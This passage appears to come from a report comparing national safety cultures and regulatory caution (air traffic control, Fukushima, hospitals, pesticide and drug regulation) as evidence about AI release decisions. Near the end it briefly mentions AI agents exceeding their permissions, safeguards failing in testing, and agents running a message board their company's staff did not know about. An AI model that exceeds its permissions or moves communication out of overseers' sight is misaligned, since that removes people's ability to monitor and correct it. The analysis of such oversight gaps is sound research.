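*China Daily*'s interest in openness also followed commercial success. It published 35 of its 54 articles in the first two months or so after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Its enthusiasm may therefore have come partly from pride in a Chinese company that happened to publish its weights.

### What the public thinks

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses early data from the latest World Values Survey, covering 40,960 people in 24 countries interviewed from 2024 onwards. When asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57.4% of those who chose one or the other said good.

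Flanders and Nungsari then tested whether people's wider values predicted their answers. They sorted respondents into 11 groups by characteristics such as religious belief, trust in institutions and attitudes to authority, but not by their opinions about AI. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49.1% in a group of religious social traditionalists to 62.2% in a group of secular individualists. Three other religious groups were above 60%, so religion alone did not explain the differences.

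Membership of these groups explained only 0.70% of the variation in individual answers. For a yes-or-no answer that 57.4% of people give, the total variance is 0.574 × 0.426, or about 0.245. The typical difference between a group and the overall average is therefore:

√(0.0070 × 0.245) ≈ 0.041, or about 4 percentage points

Broad values are therefore a weak predictor of what people think of AI. The strongest predictor across the whole sample was a belief that science and technology make the world better.

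Groups of countries with similar values also differed moderately. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, an average of 65.7% of people with an opinion thought AI was good for humanity. The average was 61.0% in a more secular group of ten that included the United States, Japan and Sweden, and 57.3% in the remaining ten, which included Kenya, Malaysia and Peru. The data don't include China, France, Germany, South Korea or the United Kingdom, so the survey can't show whether the Chinese public is more enthusiastic than the American public.

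### Why answers from different countries are hard to compare

Translation can change what a survey question means. Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so a Chinese respondent who worries about "AI safety" may be thinking of security, while an American may be thinking of a system that escapes control. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) describes a survey of people in Germany and China that used German, English and Simplified Chinese. Translating such a questionnaire back into the original language can catch plain errors, but it may miss a correctly translated word that has a broader meaning than the original.

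"Open source" is ambiguous even without translation. Paris and colleagues found 92 definitions of open AI in the newspaper articles they studied. Of these, 35 referred to source code and only six to weights. A member of the public who learned the term from a newspaper may therefore not know that the important decision is whether to release the weights, or that a company can't reverse their release.

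Respondents without an opinion are also hard to count. The World Values Survey let respondents say they had not heard of AI, but nobody in the Moroccan or Singaporean data gave that answer. This could reflect how interviewers presented the question there rather than universal awareness. Flanders and Nungsari also found that the share of a country's respondents counted as having an opinion could change by as much as 32.4 percentage points, depending on how they treated "don't know" answers.

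People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Suppose everybody in two countries mildly supports open models. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in the first country choose 5 when they agree, while people in the second avoid the ends and choose 4. The averages differ by a point although the opinions are the same. Researchers can check for this by asking everyone to rate the same short, invented case. If people in the first country also rate that case a point higher, the original gap probably came from how people use the scale.

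Some answers also depend on what people feel free to say. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that when President Xi encouraged open source in July 2026, he also called for early-warning systems to keep AI secure. A Chinese engineer who praises open models in an interview may therefore be sincere or may be repeating official policy. Expressing worry about AI's dangers is politically safe too, so open criticism of how the government handles those dangers would be a better test of candour.

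American employees also have reasons to be careful about what they say. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, its remaining staff might hesitate to tell a pollster that the company releases models too early. Xu and Castro let interviewees choose not to be recorded, which probably helped some speak freely.

A list experiment offers stronger protection. Researchers show half the staff three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "My company releases models too early." Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. If the two groups' averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% agree with the added statement. But the method needs large samples, and most safety teams are small.

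### From attitudes to release decisions

The exact questions show how far most of this evidence is from a release decision.

| Source | Who answered | Question |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | Agree or disagree: "Advanced AI models should be open-source" |
| Xu and Castro | 24 Chinese and British experts | "What worries you most about AI safety?" |
| Flanders and Nungsari | 40,960 members of the public | Whether AI is good or bad for humanity |

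A release committee considers a particular model, its test results and its safeguards. A member who thinks AI is good for humanity could still vote to withhold a model that helps people make weapons.

The people on that committee are not average citizens either. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of AI researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. This 30-point gap is far larger than the gaps between the World Values Survey's groups of countries, although the questions differed. Companies also choose whom to hire and promote, so two companies in the same city can have very different committees.

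National differences in attitudes to openness don't closely match differences in release practice. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models much more often than American companies do, but Chinese and British experts had similar views on openness. In a survey where Americans were the largest national group, most researchers wanted advanced models to be open source, yet most leading American developers keep theirs closed. If researchers' opinions determined which models were released, American companies would probably publish more of theirs.

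Asian practitioners' enthusiasm for technology could explain why Chinese companies release models quickly, but not why some release them openly, since a company can release a model quickly by selling access. It also doesn't explain why DeepSeek publishes the weights of its strongest models while ByteDance keeps its strongest models closed. Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practices between developers as well as between jurisdictions, so even a perfectly measured national average would hide much of the variation.

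A more useful survey would give safety staff at several companies in each country the same description and test results for one model. Respondents would estimate how likely the model was to cause serious harm, and say how much risk they would accept and whether they would sell access, publish the weights or wait. Researchers could then tell whether staff disagreed about the danger or about how much danger was acceptable. They could also compare answers within each company before attributing any difference to country.

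## National culture and safety in aviation, nuclear power and hospitals

Air traffic controllers across Europe do similar work under many of the same rules, so differences between countries are easier to interpret than in surveys of AI practitioners, whose jobs, employers and products all vary. Studies of controllers and of workers in other dangerous industries show clear differences in safety culture between countries, but give much weaker evidence that national culture causes them.

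### Air traffic control in 17 countries

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, responded the next year with a program to measure and improve safety culture, according to LSE's *Measuring and improving safety culture in the aviation industry*. More than 30 national air traffic services have since used the program's questionnaire.

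In *Safety sans frontières*, Reader, Noort and colleagues (2015) analysed answers from 5,176 operational staff, such as controllers and their supervisors, and 1,230 managers in 17 countries. Respondents rated their agreement with 19 statements covering six dimensions of safety culture. The researchers then correlated the staff's answers with Hofstede's published country scores for uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with ambiguity. They didn't ask the staff about their own values, because answering both sets of questions at once might have created an artificial link between the two.

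| Dimension | Example statement | Correlation with uncertainty avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | "My manager is committed to safety" | −0.30 |
| Collaborating for safety | "People who raise safety issues are seen as troublemakers" (scored in reverse) | −0.33 |
| Incident reporting | "Voicing concerns about safety is encouraged" | −0.40 |
| Communication | "There is good communication up and down the organization about safety" | −0.35 |
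| Colleague commitment | "My colleagues are committed to safety" | −0.27 |
| Safety support | "We have sufficient staff to do our work safely" | −0.38 |

All six correlations are negative, so staff in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance described a weaker safety culture. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other predicts. For incident reporting that is (−0.40)², or 16%, and for colleague commitment it is about 7%.

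Hofstede's other dimensions also correlated negatively with safety culture. The correlations for short-term orientation, a focus on immediate results over future ones, ranged from −0.13 to −0.38, about as strong as those for uncertainty avoidance. Southern European countries tend to score high on both dimensions, so these data can't show which of the two matters.

Reader and colleagues also grouped the countries into four regions and used a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ on several measures at once. The differences were moderate to large, with effect sizes from 0.067 to 0.234. Northern Europe scored highest and southern Europe lowest on every dimension except colleague commitment, where the south was about level with the east and west. Average scores for incident reporting show how large the gap could be:

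| Region | Operational staff | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.08 | 4.17 |
| Western Europe | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.00 | 3.37 |
| Southern Europe | 2.26 | 3.55 |

Southern managers viewed incident reporting much more favorably than did the people who would have to do it. *Safety culture and power* (Tear, Reader and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern among 13,573 air traffic staff. Managers were generally more positive than front-line staff, and the gap was wider in countries with high power distance, where people more readily accept unequal power.

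*The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (Noort, Reader and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test for uncertainty avoidance with 13,616 employees in 21 countries and again found a negative association. It is only a partial replication because the same four researchers wrote both papers and used data from the same European program.

### How far the air traffic results can be trusted

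Reader and colleagues reported that chance would produce correlations like theirs less than one time in a thousand. That calculation treats 6,407 employees as independent observations, but everyone in a country has the same Hofstede score, so there are only 17. With 17 observations, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.48 to pass the usual 5% test. The correlation between national averages would probably be stronger than the one between individuals, because averaging removes differences between colleagues. The result may therefore still pass that test, but it's far less certain than reported.

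Some regional averages also depend heavily on one employer. Of the 1,916 operational staff in the southern group, 1,258 worked for a single air traffic service. If that service had been in a bitter labor dispute, for example, the region would have looked worse.

A more basic problem is that the study included only one organization from each country. A low score in one country could come from its national culture, its air traffic service, its safety regulator or its budget, and the study's data can't separate these causes. Reader and colleagues suggest studying a single company, such as an airline, that operates in many countries under one management.

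Reader and colleagues checked whether the questionnaire measured the same thing everywhere, using multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They divided respondents into eight groups, the operational staff and the managers in each of four regions, and found that the statements clustered into the same six dimensions in every group. They then applied a stricter test, of whether people with the same underlying opinion would give the same answer to each statement. When they assumed this was true, the model's fit index fell by 0.152, although they had set a limit of 0.01. Most of the poor fit came from operational staff. The researchers interpret this as a possible sign of real differences in safety culture, but controllers in different regions may also have used the answer scale differently.

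### Why discomfort with ambiguity went with weaker scores

The negative correlations are surprising, because people who dislike ambiguity might be expected to take more care over safety. Reader and colleagues suggest that these people rely more on fixed procedures, which can't cover every emergency. They may also avoid admitting a mistake or criticizing a manager, because they can't predict the consequences. Noort and colleagues suggest that they are also more anxious about risk and less open to other points of view. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

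The result is less surprising because most of the statements measure whether staff speak openly and get support, and none measures how cautious they are. A controller could be extremely careful with aircraft and still be afraid to report an error.

Anxiety might lower the scores without making anyone less safe. Two controllers could work in equally well-staffed control rooms, and the more anxious one would be less likely to agree that there were enough staff.

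Noort and colleagues worry that international comparisons will always make organizations in some countries look bad, and they propose adjusting scores for uncertainty avoidance. Suppose air traffic services average 3.8 in countries with low uncertainty avoidance and 3.2 in countries with high uncertainty avoidance. A service in the second group that scores 3.5 is 0.3 above its group's average, while a service in the first group that scores 3.6 is 0.2 below its group's average. The adjustment helps find good practice in unexpected places. But if staff in a country really do hide mistakes, the adjustment doesn't make those mistakes less dangerous.

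### Airline pilots and nuclear operators

Merritt (2000) surveyed about 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries to see whether Hofstede's dimensions would reappear within one profession. National differences persisted even though pilots fly the same aircraft and have similar training wherever they live. The pilots' national scores correlated with Hofstede's at 0.96 for individualism, 0.87 for power distance and 0.68 for uncertainty avoidance. Merritt got these figures after dropping the requirement to use Hofstede's exact questions, which made a close match easier to find.

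Yorio, Edwards and Hoeneveld, in *Safety culture across cultures*, cite Merritt's conclusion that national culture affects pilots' attitudes and behavior even though their profession is heavily regulated. That doesn't show that culture affects accident rates. Researchers have also linked power distance to plane crashes, but Enomoto and Geisler point out that earlier studies of this kind didn't account for national income or weather. Income matters because a poorer country may have both steeper hierarchies and worse airports.

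Rochlin and von Meier (1994) visited nuclear plants in the United States and western Europe and talked to control room operators. They found operators running similar reactors in noticeably different ways, for instance relying more on written procedures or more on their own technical knowledge. More than one style seemed to work. A questionnaire based on one country's idea of good practice could therefore give a low score to a plant that is safe in a different way. But visits to a few plants can't establish how safe each style is, because even a badly run reactor will usually go for years without a serious accident.

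### Fukushima and the argument from national character

The best-known claim that national culture caused an accident concerns the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "made in Japan" in his introduction to the report's English edition. He blamed habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority, and suggested that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same.

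Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specializes in Japan, objected that blaming the accident on Japanese culture excuses the people who made the decisions. It also makes it hard to know what to fix.

The commission's own findings support Curtis. It concluded that the accident was man-made, and that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the regulators had known about weaknesses and failed to correct them. In 2008 TEPCO's staff estimated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 meters at the plant, which was designed to withstand less than 6. The company asked for more study and did not build higher defenses. The nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which gave it a reason to avoid embarrassing the industry. This conflict of interest was not unique to Japan. The United States had a similar arrangement until it split its Atomic Energy Commission in the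 1970s.

Onagawa, a Japanese plant owned by a different company, was closer to the earthquake's epicenter than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 meters. Its builders had put it almost 15 meters above sea level, and its reactors shut down safely. The two plants shared a national culture and a regulator, so neither the culture nor the regulator can explain why only one company prepared for a large tsunami.

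Deference may still have made it harder for TEPCO's engineers to press their warning. But engineers at Morton Thiokol also failed to stop the *Challenger* launch, even though Americans have a reputation for speaking up. To show that deference mattered more in Japan, researchers would need to compare how often Japanese and foreign engineers raised similar warnings and how their managers responded, a comparison that an inquiry into a single accident can't make.

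### Nurses in four countries

*Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals* (Granel-Giménez, Palmieri and colleagues, 2022) studied two hospitals each in Croatia, Hungary, Spain and Sweden, so that it could compare hospitals within a country as well as between countries. It drew on 538 survey responses from nurses, 24 interviews and 147 hours of observing nurses at work.

Answers differed more between countries than between hospitals in the same country. Granel-Giménez and colleagues accept that either national culture or the structure of the health systems could explain this. In Croatia, for example, 88% of the nurses worked more than 40 hours a week, compared with 25% in Spain.

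Uncertainty avoidance alone fits the results poorly. Sweden has the lowest Hofstede score of the four countries, 29, and its nurses were the most positive about teamwork within their units, at 83%. The other three countries all score between 80 and 86, but their teamwork figures varied widely, from 74% in Hungary to 67% in Spain and 56% in Croatia. Swedish nurses also considered the reporting of safety events a weakness, although reporting was the dimension most closely associated with low uncertainty avoidance in the air traffic study.

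The observations sometimes contradicted the survey. Hungarian nurses rated teamwork highly, but the researcher who watched them found that they dealt with doctors politely and only to a limited extent, and that the relationship seemed hierarchical. One Croatian emergency nurse compared nurses to servants of the doctors. Nurses may have been thinking only of other nurses when they rated teamwork, or they may have considered the hierarchy normal. An observer from another country can notice habits that insiders take for granted, but may also misread them.

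### National averages and individual people

The air traffic studies depend on Hofstede's scores, which the management scholar Brendan McSweeney criticized in 2002. In some countries, very few IBM employees had answered the original surveys. In Pakistan, 37 people answered the first survey and 70 the second. McSweeney's main objection was that Hofstede assumed, without showing it, that any difference between IBM's offices was national. The offices could also have differed in their local management or in the kind of people who chose to work for an American company.

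Hofstede replied that he had compared people in similar jobs at the same company, so nationality was the most obvious remaining difference. He also pointed out that his scores predicted many facts about countries that had nothing to do with IBM. These arguments reasonably defend the scores as rough descriptions of countries, but they don't show that the values the scores describe cause anything.

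A second large project, GLOBE, avoided reliance on a single employer by surveying more than 17,000 people in 951 organizations. According to Yorio and colleagues, it found that organizations' values tend to reflect those of the surrounding society. The two projects disagree on uncertainty avoidance, although Yorio and colleagues consider GLOBE's dimensions largely consistent with Hofstede's. GLOBE measured how far people in a society rely on rules and planning in practice, and it places Sweden near the top and Greece near the bottom. Hofstede ranks Greece first in the world and Sweden among the lowest. Reader and colleagues' surprising result could therefore depend partly on their choice of scale. With GLOBE's measure of practice, they might have found that *more* uncertainty avoidance went with better safety culture.

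Even a reliable national pattern may not apply to individuals. Suppose people in one country are relaxed about ambiguity and usually report mistakes, while people in another are anxious about it and usually don't. Within each country, the more anxious people could still report more mistakes than their colleagues, and a manager who expected them to report fewer would be wrong.

Kaklamanos surveyed employees at a Greek cement plant for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The influence of national culture on safety incident reporting*. The survey combined Hofstede's questions with questions about reporting safety incidents. Individual employees' cultural values did not predict their attitudes to reporting, and Kaklamanos rejected every hypothesis. The employees also said that they believed in reporting and trusted management to handle safety, contrary to what the air traffic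 results would suggest for Greece.

Kaklamanos's sample was barely large enough for the statistics, and everyone in it worked at one plant in one country, so he couldn't test whether Greeks differ from other nationalities. The null result still counts against using Hofstede's questions to predict what a particular employee will do.

Defenders of national-culture research mostly accept this. Yorio and colleagues say that people in a country don't all hold the same values, and that shared values only make some behaviors easier than others. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, goes further and calls national culture one of the best predictors of attitudes and performance at work, well ahead of age or education. But its examples, such as job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, are not directly about safety.

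Employers also make a difference within a country. *Assessment of workplace safety climate among power sector employees* compared multinational and local companies in Pakistan's power industry. The multinationals met the survey's threshold for a good safety climate. At the local companies, staff rated management suspiciously well compared with how they rated their fellow workers, and the researchers concluded that staff were afraid to criticize their bosses even in an anonymous survey.

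### Whether safety-culture scores predict accidents

A good score matters little unless it is associated with fewer accidents. Reader and colleagues collected no accident data, and two case studies suggest that the scores can be badly wrong.

*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports a 2013 survey of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. For each of 28 topics, crew members chose which of five descriptions best fitted their workplace. Each description matched a level of maturity, from "pathological" (the worst) to "generative" (the best). Within weeks of the survey, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing.

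The survey had rated the squadron as very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in deciding when to break rules. A separate accident inquiry identified these two areas as causes. Antonsen (2009) had found a similar mismatch in the oil and gas industry between a survey and the inquiry into a major incident.

Neither case proves that the surveys are useless. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members replied, and it had one accident. The rating would be very useful if well-rated squadrons had an accident every 50 years and badly rated ones had one every 10, but well-rated squadrons would still sometimes have accidents. The accident inquiry is also an imperfect standard for judging the survey, because investigators who know that something went wrong will look for faults they might otherwise have ignored.

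Studies that cover more workplaces give the surveys some support. For *Safety climate, safety management practice and safety performance in offshore environments*, Mearns, Whitaker and Flin surveyed staff on 13 oil and gas installations and compared the answers with official accident statistics and workers' own reports. Answers to some parts of the survey were associated with accidents. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues also list several studies that link safety culture or climate to errors, minor injuries or safer behavior. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but habits that prevent them may not prevent major accidents such as explosions.

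In air traffic control the test is hardly possible. A joint paper by EUROCONTROL/FAA, the European network manager and the American aviation regulator, considers it almost impossible to connect work on safety culture with outcomes, since accidents are so rare and have so many other causes. If each of 17 national services had a major accident once in 50 years, researchers would expect this many in a decade:

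17 × 10 / 50 = 3.4

Three or four accidents are too few to show whether services with low scores have more of them.

### What applies to AI companies

National culture scores should predict less at AI companies than in air traffic control. The air traffic staff were mostly citizens of the country they worked in, while leading AI developers hire from all over the world. Hofstede's score for the United States is weak evidence about a team in San Francisco whose members grew up in India, France and China. A company that wants to know whether its staff will challenge a manager can ask them. Airlines have a similar problem with foreign crews. The Flight Safety Foundation describes national culture as something to consider when hiring pilots from abroad, but warns that a country's typical traits don't apply to everyone from it.

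Unlike an AI company, a national air traffic service doesn't lose customers to a faster rival when it delays a change. Cultural differences may therefore be easier to see in air traffic services than at AI companies, where commercial pressure can outweigh them.

The results still suggest how national culture could affect releases. Discomfort with ambiguity might lead executives to demand more proof that a model is safe. If the air traffic pattern holds, the same discomfort might also make researchers less willing to report that a test went badly. The company would then have a strict release rule but poor information, and the two effects could cancel out. This would be hard to detect, because outsiders would see the rule and the release but not whether bad results went unreported.

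The most useful measure to borrow is the gap between managers' and front-line staff's answers. An AI company could ask its executives and its safety researchers whether people who raise concerns are seen as troublemakers, then compare the answers by team. If only the executives were satisfied, that would be a warning sign regardless of anyone's nationality. The company would need to write many of its own questions, though, since the air traffic questionnaire worked across countries partly because its designers built it around controllers' work.

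Companies can also change these habits without changing a country's culture. LSE describes a large air traffic service where incident reports rose by up to 80% after it used the program. LSE has an interest in presenting its research as successful, and reports can rise because there are more incidents or because people report them more honestly. But the service also got better information about errors, so more honest reporting is the more likely explanation.

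AI companies have no long accident record to check such a survey against, but smaller events, such as agents exceeding their permissions or safeguards failing in testing, happen often enough to count. A company could survey its teams and then see whether those with low scores had more of these events over the following year. It would have to detect the events through automatic monitoring, because a team that hides its problems would otherwise appear to have the fewest.

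Even an honest survey can only reveal what staff know, and OpenAI's staff didn't know about their agents' message board.

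## Why countries set different limits for medicines and chemicals

Regulators in different countries often judge the same chemical or medicine from nearly the same evidence, and they publish their decisions. These decisions are more direct evidence of caution than safety-culture surveys are. American and European regulators set very different limits for some hazards, but neither is consistently stricter.

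### Pesticides in drinking water

The United States sets a separate drinking-water limit for each pesticide it regulates. Its Environmental Protection Agency examines how toxic the pesticide is and compares the health benefits of a proposed limit with the costs. The European Union instead applies one limit, 0.1 micrograms per litre, to almost every pesticide in approved use. Clahsen and colleagues call this a "surrogate zero", a precautionary limit that stands in for no pesticide in the water.

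The EU limits the weedkillers atrazine and glyphosate to 0.1 micrograms each per litre of water. The American limit is 3 micrograms for atrazine, which is 30 times higher, and 700 micrograms for glyphosate, which is 7,000 times higher.

The EU chose to keep pesticides out of drinking water almost regardless of how toxic each one is. Pesticides vary greatly in toxicity, so a limit that is the same for nearly all of them can't be an estimate of the dose at which each becomes harmful. The gap between the European and American limits for glyphosate therefore doesn't mean that European scientists think it is 7,000 times as dangerous as American scientists do. The American method is closer to the decision rule for releasing AI models, because it weighs expected harm against the cost of avoiding it.

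Both methods have drawbacks. The EU's uniform limit means a water company may have to pay to remove traces that would harm nobody. In the United States, a pesticide has no federal limit until the agency has enough evidence to set one. The EU therefore places the burden of proof on those who would leave a pesticide in the water, while the United States places more of that burden on the agency that wants to restrict the pesticide.

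### Disagreements about evidence and about acceptable risk

The pesticide limits mostly reflect normative ambiguity, meaning different views of acceptable risk. Bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics, is a better example of interpretative ambiguity, meaning disagreement about evidence, because assessments have reached very different conclusions about whether it poses a risk.

A limit alone doesn't reveal which kind of disagreement produced it. Suppose two agencies study an experiment in which rats develop slight liver changes at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but not at 1 milligram. Agency A considers the changes harmless and treats 10 milligrams as safe for rats. Agency B considers them early damage and uses 1 milligram. Both then divide by 100, a customary allowance for differences between animals and people and among people:

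Agency A: 10 / 100 = 0.1 milligrams

Agency B: 1 / 100 = 0.01 milligrams

Now suppose Agency B agrees that the liver changes are harmless but wants ten times as much protection for children. It divides 10 by 1,000 and gets 0.01 milligrams again. Only Agency B's written reasons would show whether it disagreed with Agency A about the rats or about acceptable risk.

People other than experts also influence limits. Clahsen and colleagues review eight frameworks, each of which suggests a different reason why countries set different limits.

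| Framework | Possible reason for the difference |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Experts rely on different studies or interpret them differently |
| Expert roles | Advisers need different amounts of certainty before they recommend action |
| Psychometric research | People in one country find the hazard more dreadful or unfamiliar |
| Cultural theory of risk | Influential groups have different beliefs about nature, freedom and fairness |
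| Participatory approaches | One country gives affected people more say |
| Advocacy coalitions | Different alliances of officials, companies and campaigners dominate |
| Social amplification | Publicity turns the hazard into a scandal in only one country |
| Hofstede's national cultures | Countries differ in how much they value competition or protection of the vulnerable |

Only Hofstede's framework traces the difference in limits mainly to values measured across a whole country. Some of the other causes, such as public opinion, can change within weeks. In 1995, for example, Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil-storage buoy, after a Greenpeace campaign caused a public outcry. Shell dismantled the buoy on shore instead, although that may have been the worse option.

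The choice of adviser can also matter. Clahsen and colleagues cite research in which specialists on electromagnetic fields disagreed with one another about whether extra precautions were necessary, as did specialists on air pollution. Two governments with the same values could therefore get different advice because they asked different people.

Clahsen and colleagues chose the frameworks from their own knowledge and did not test them against real decisions. The explanations also overlap, since a scandal can frighten the public, whose fear can then make the scandal worse.

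### Caution across 100 risks

Famous disputes that make Europe look more cautious than the United States, such as the one over genetically modified food, may be unusual. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) therefore took a random sample of risks for *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They collected 403 lists of risks from 252 sources and removed duplicates and risks that concerned other regions, which left 2,878 distinct risks. From these they drew 100, including 17 from the workplace, 13 from transport and 8 from medical treatment.

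Two researchers separately judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 for a tie or if they couldn't tell. Whichever side regulated first counted as stricter each year until the other caught up, so the scores reflected early action as well as strict rules. The researchers settled their differences by discussion and gave less weight to judgments they were unsure about.

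The average score was +0.04 with these weights and −0.02 without them. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The individual risks followed several patterns:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
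| Repeated changes or another complex pattern | 12 |

Of the 20 risks on which one side was stricter throughout, Europe was stricter on 11 and the United States on nine. The United States was clearly stricter on alcohol, tobacco and other drugs, although the sample included only three risks of that type.

The method probably overstates the number of ties. For 12 of the 33 risks with equal scores, the researchers found no information about regulation on either side. They also counted every risk equally, so a strict rule on a minor hazard could cancel out a lax rule on a deadly one. They compared written rules, not enforcement, so their result is better evidence that the two sides wrote similar rules than that they protected people equally well.

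In this study too, "Europe" was a composite of several countries. The researchers looked for the strictest European rule on each risk, which might come from Germany for one and Sweden for another, and they counted American states that had acted earlier or more strictly than the federal government. Their average can't show how cautious any single European country was.

### Vogel's account of a reversal

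David Vogel, an American political scientist who wrote a 2012 book on the subject, argues in The Regulatory Review that the United States was usually stricter than Europe until around 1990, for instance on car emissions, new drugs and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since then, he writes, the EU has more often been stricter, as it was on genetically modified crops, beef hormones and chemical safety.

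Vogel gives three reasons. Europeans became more alarmed about new risks than Americans did. American politicians divided along party lines over regulation, while European conservatives often continued to support it. Finally, American procedures were increasingly designed to avoid restricting something harmless, while the EU's precautionary principle was meant to avoid permitting something harmful.

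The random sample gives this account only weak support. Hammitt and colleagues found a slight shift toward European strictness after about 1990. Over the whole period, 16 risks moved one step toward Europe, either from a tie to a European lead or from an American lead to a tie, and 5 moved two steps, from an American lead to a European one. In the other direction, 13 moved one step and 1 moved two. The net change in the average unweighted score was therefore:

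((16 + 2 × 5) − (13 + 2 × 1)) / 100 = 0.11

That is a small change on a scale from −1 to +1. The two researchers' scores differed from each other by that much on average, although both showed a similar trend.

Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, replied to Vogel that only 5% of the sampled risks showed his full reversal. Several of them had also worked on the 2005 study, so their reply is not an independent check. They blamed the disagreement mainly on how Vogel chose his cases, and named prominent counterexamples, such as mad cow disease, tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, on which the United States had become stricter. They also questioned the timing in his explanation, since American presidents had required cost-benefit reviews of regulation well before 1990 and the EU adopted similar reviews from 2001.

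Hammitt and colleagues' random sample is better evidence about regulation in general. Vogel's cases may be more relevant to AI, because advanced AI provokes public argument as genetically modified crops did, whereas most workplace hazards are met with indifference. But neither side believes that fixed national attitudes to risk determine regulation. Public alarm, party politics and legal procedures can all change within a decade or two.

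### How countries test claims to knowledge

Two countries can reach equally strict rules through very different kinds of argument. Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and technology, uses the term "civic epistemology" for a society's established ways of testing claims to knowledge before acting on them. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), she compared how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with biotechnology.

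In Jasanoff's account, Americans tend to test claims by having opposing sides openly attack each other's evidence, often in court. American officials defend their decisions with numbers and formal analysis. The British rely more on experienced people whom the public trusts to judge on its behalf. Germans rely more on expert bodies that include the main points of view and work toward agreement.

The same evidence could be enough for regulators in one country but not in another. An American agency might want a risk estimate that would hold up in court, while a British committee might act on the judgment of its respected members. The American practice of setting a separate limit for each pesticide, with an analysis of costs and benefits, fits Jasanoff's description well.

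These habits don't make a country strict or lax. In the United States, a company may sue for a weaker limit, or campaigners may sue for a stronger one. Hammitt and colleagues cite Jasanoff's earlier suggestion that legal conflict makes American regulation more precautionary, but they found that it was no more precautionary on average.

Jasanoff's idea is also hard to test, because a researcher who already knows what a country decided can usually find a national habit that seems to explain it. The US government's secretive reviews of AI models in 2026 fit the American pattern poorly, because outsiders could not challenge the evidence. Governments may behave differently when they consider a technology a matter of national security.

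### Decisions on the same medicines

Medicines allow a closer comparison, because companies often submit the same trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Officials from both agencies compared their decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% at first and on 98% after companies reapplied or asked for a re-examination, according to Paquet. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that the FDA initially declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, while the EMA initially declined only one that the FDA approved.

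The EMA often had more evidence than the FDA, though, because companies tend to apply to it later, when their trials have produced more data (Lau and Seifert, 2025, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*). The other main reason the agencies disagreed was that they interpreted the same evidence about a drug's effectiveness differently. The two agencies have joint working groups, which the EMA thinks may have brought their scientific approaches closer together.

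Lau and Seifert describe disagreements in both directions. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid plaques, deposits of protein in the brain. The two agencies disagreed mainly about the evidence. The EMA rejected the drug partly because it did not accept that fewer plaques meant patients would get better.

European regulators approved roxadustat, a drug for anemia caused by kidney failure, in the same year that the FDA rejected it. Both agencies recognized a risk of blood clots, but the EMA decided that the benefits outweighed it and required the company to manage it, while the FDA asked for more trials. The agencies seem to have disagreed about how much risk was acceptable, although the evidence was also harder to trust because one of the companies behind the drug had changed its analysis of the results after the trials.

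The EU takes about twice as long as the FDA to review cancer drugs. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 cancer drugs to which the FDA gave early approval between 2019 and 2023, before any other agency had approved them. For the 28 that the EU later approved, the median review took 214 days at the FDA and 419 in Europe. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* (Lythgoe and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap for cancer treatments from 2010 to 2019, with medians of 200 and 426 days.

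Some of this gap has nothing to do with caution. In Lythgoe and colleagues' data, the European Commission took a median of 62 days to formally adopt a decision after the EMA's scientific committee had finished. Review times can also include periods when an agency is waiting for the company to answer questions. Both agencies get most of their money for drug regulation from industry fees, but Lau and Seifert point out that the FDA's fees come with targets for fast reviews, while the EMA works to deadlines set in law.

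Kim and colleagues also checked how the agencies used the same evidence. For 24 drugs, the EMA relied on the same main trial as the FDA and almost always measured benefit in the same way. But it used data from a different date in 21 cases, usually a later one, and analysed a different group of patients in 16. Two agencies can therefore cite the same trial but judge different results. The comparison leaves out drugs that the EU had not approved, and the agencies may have disagreed most about those.

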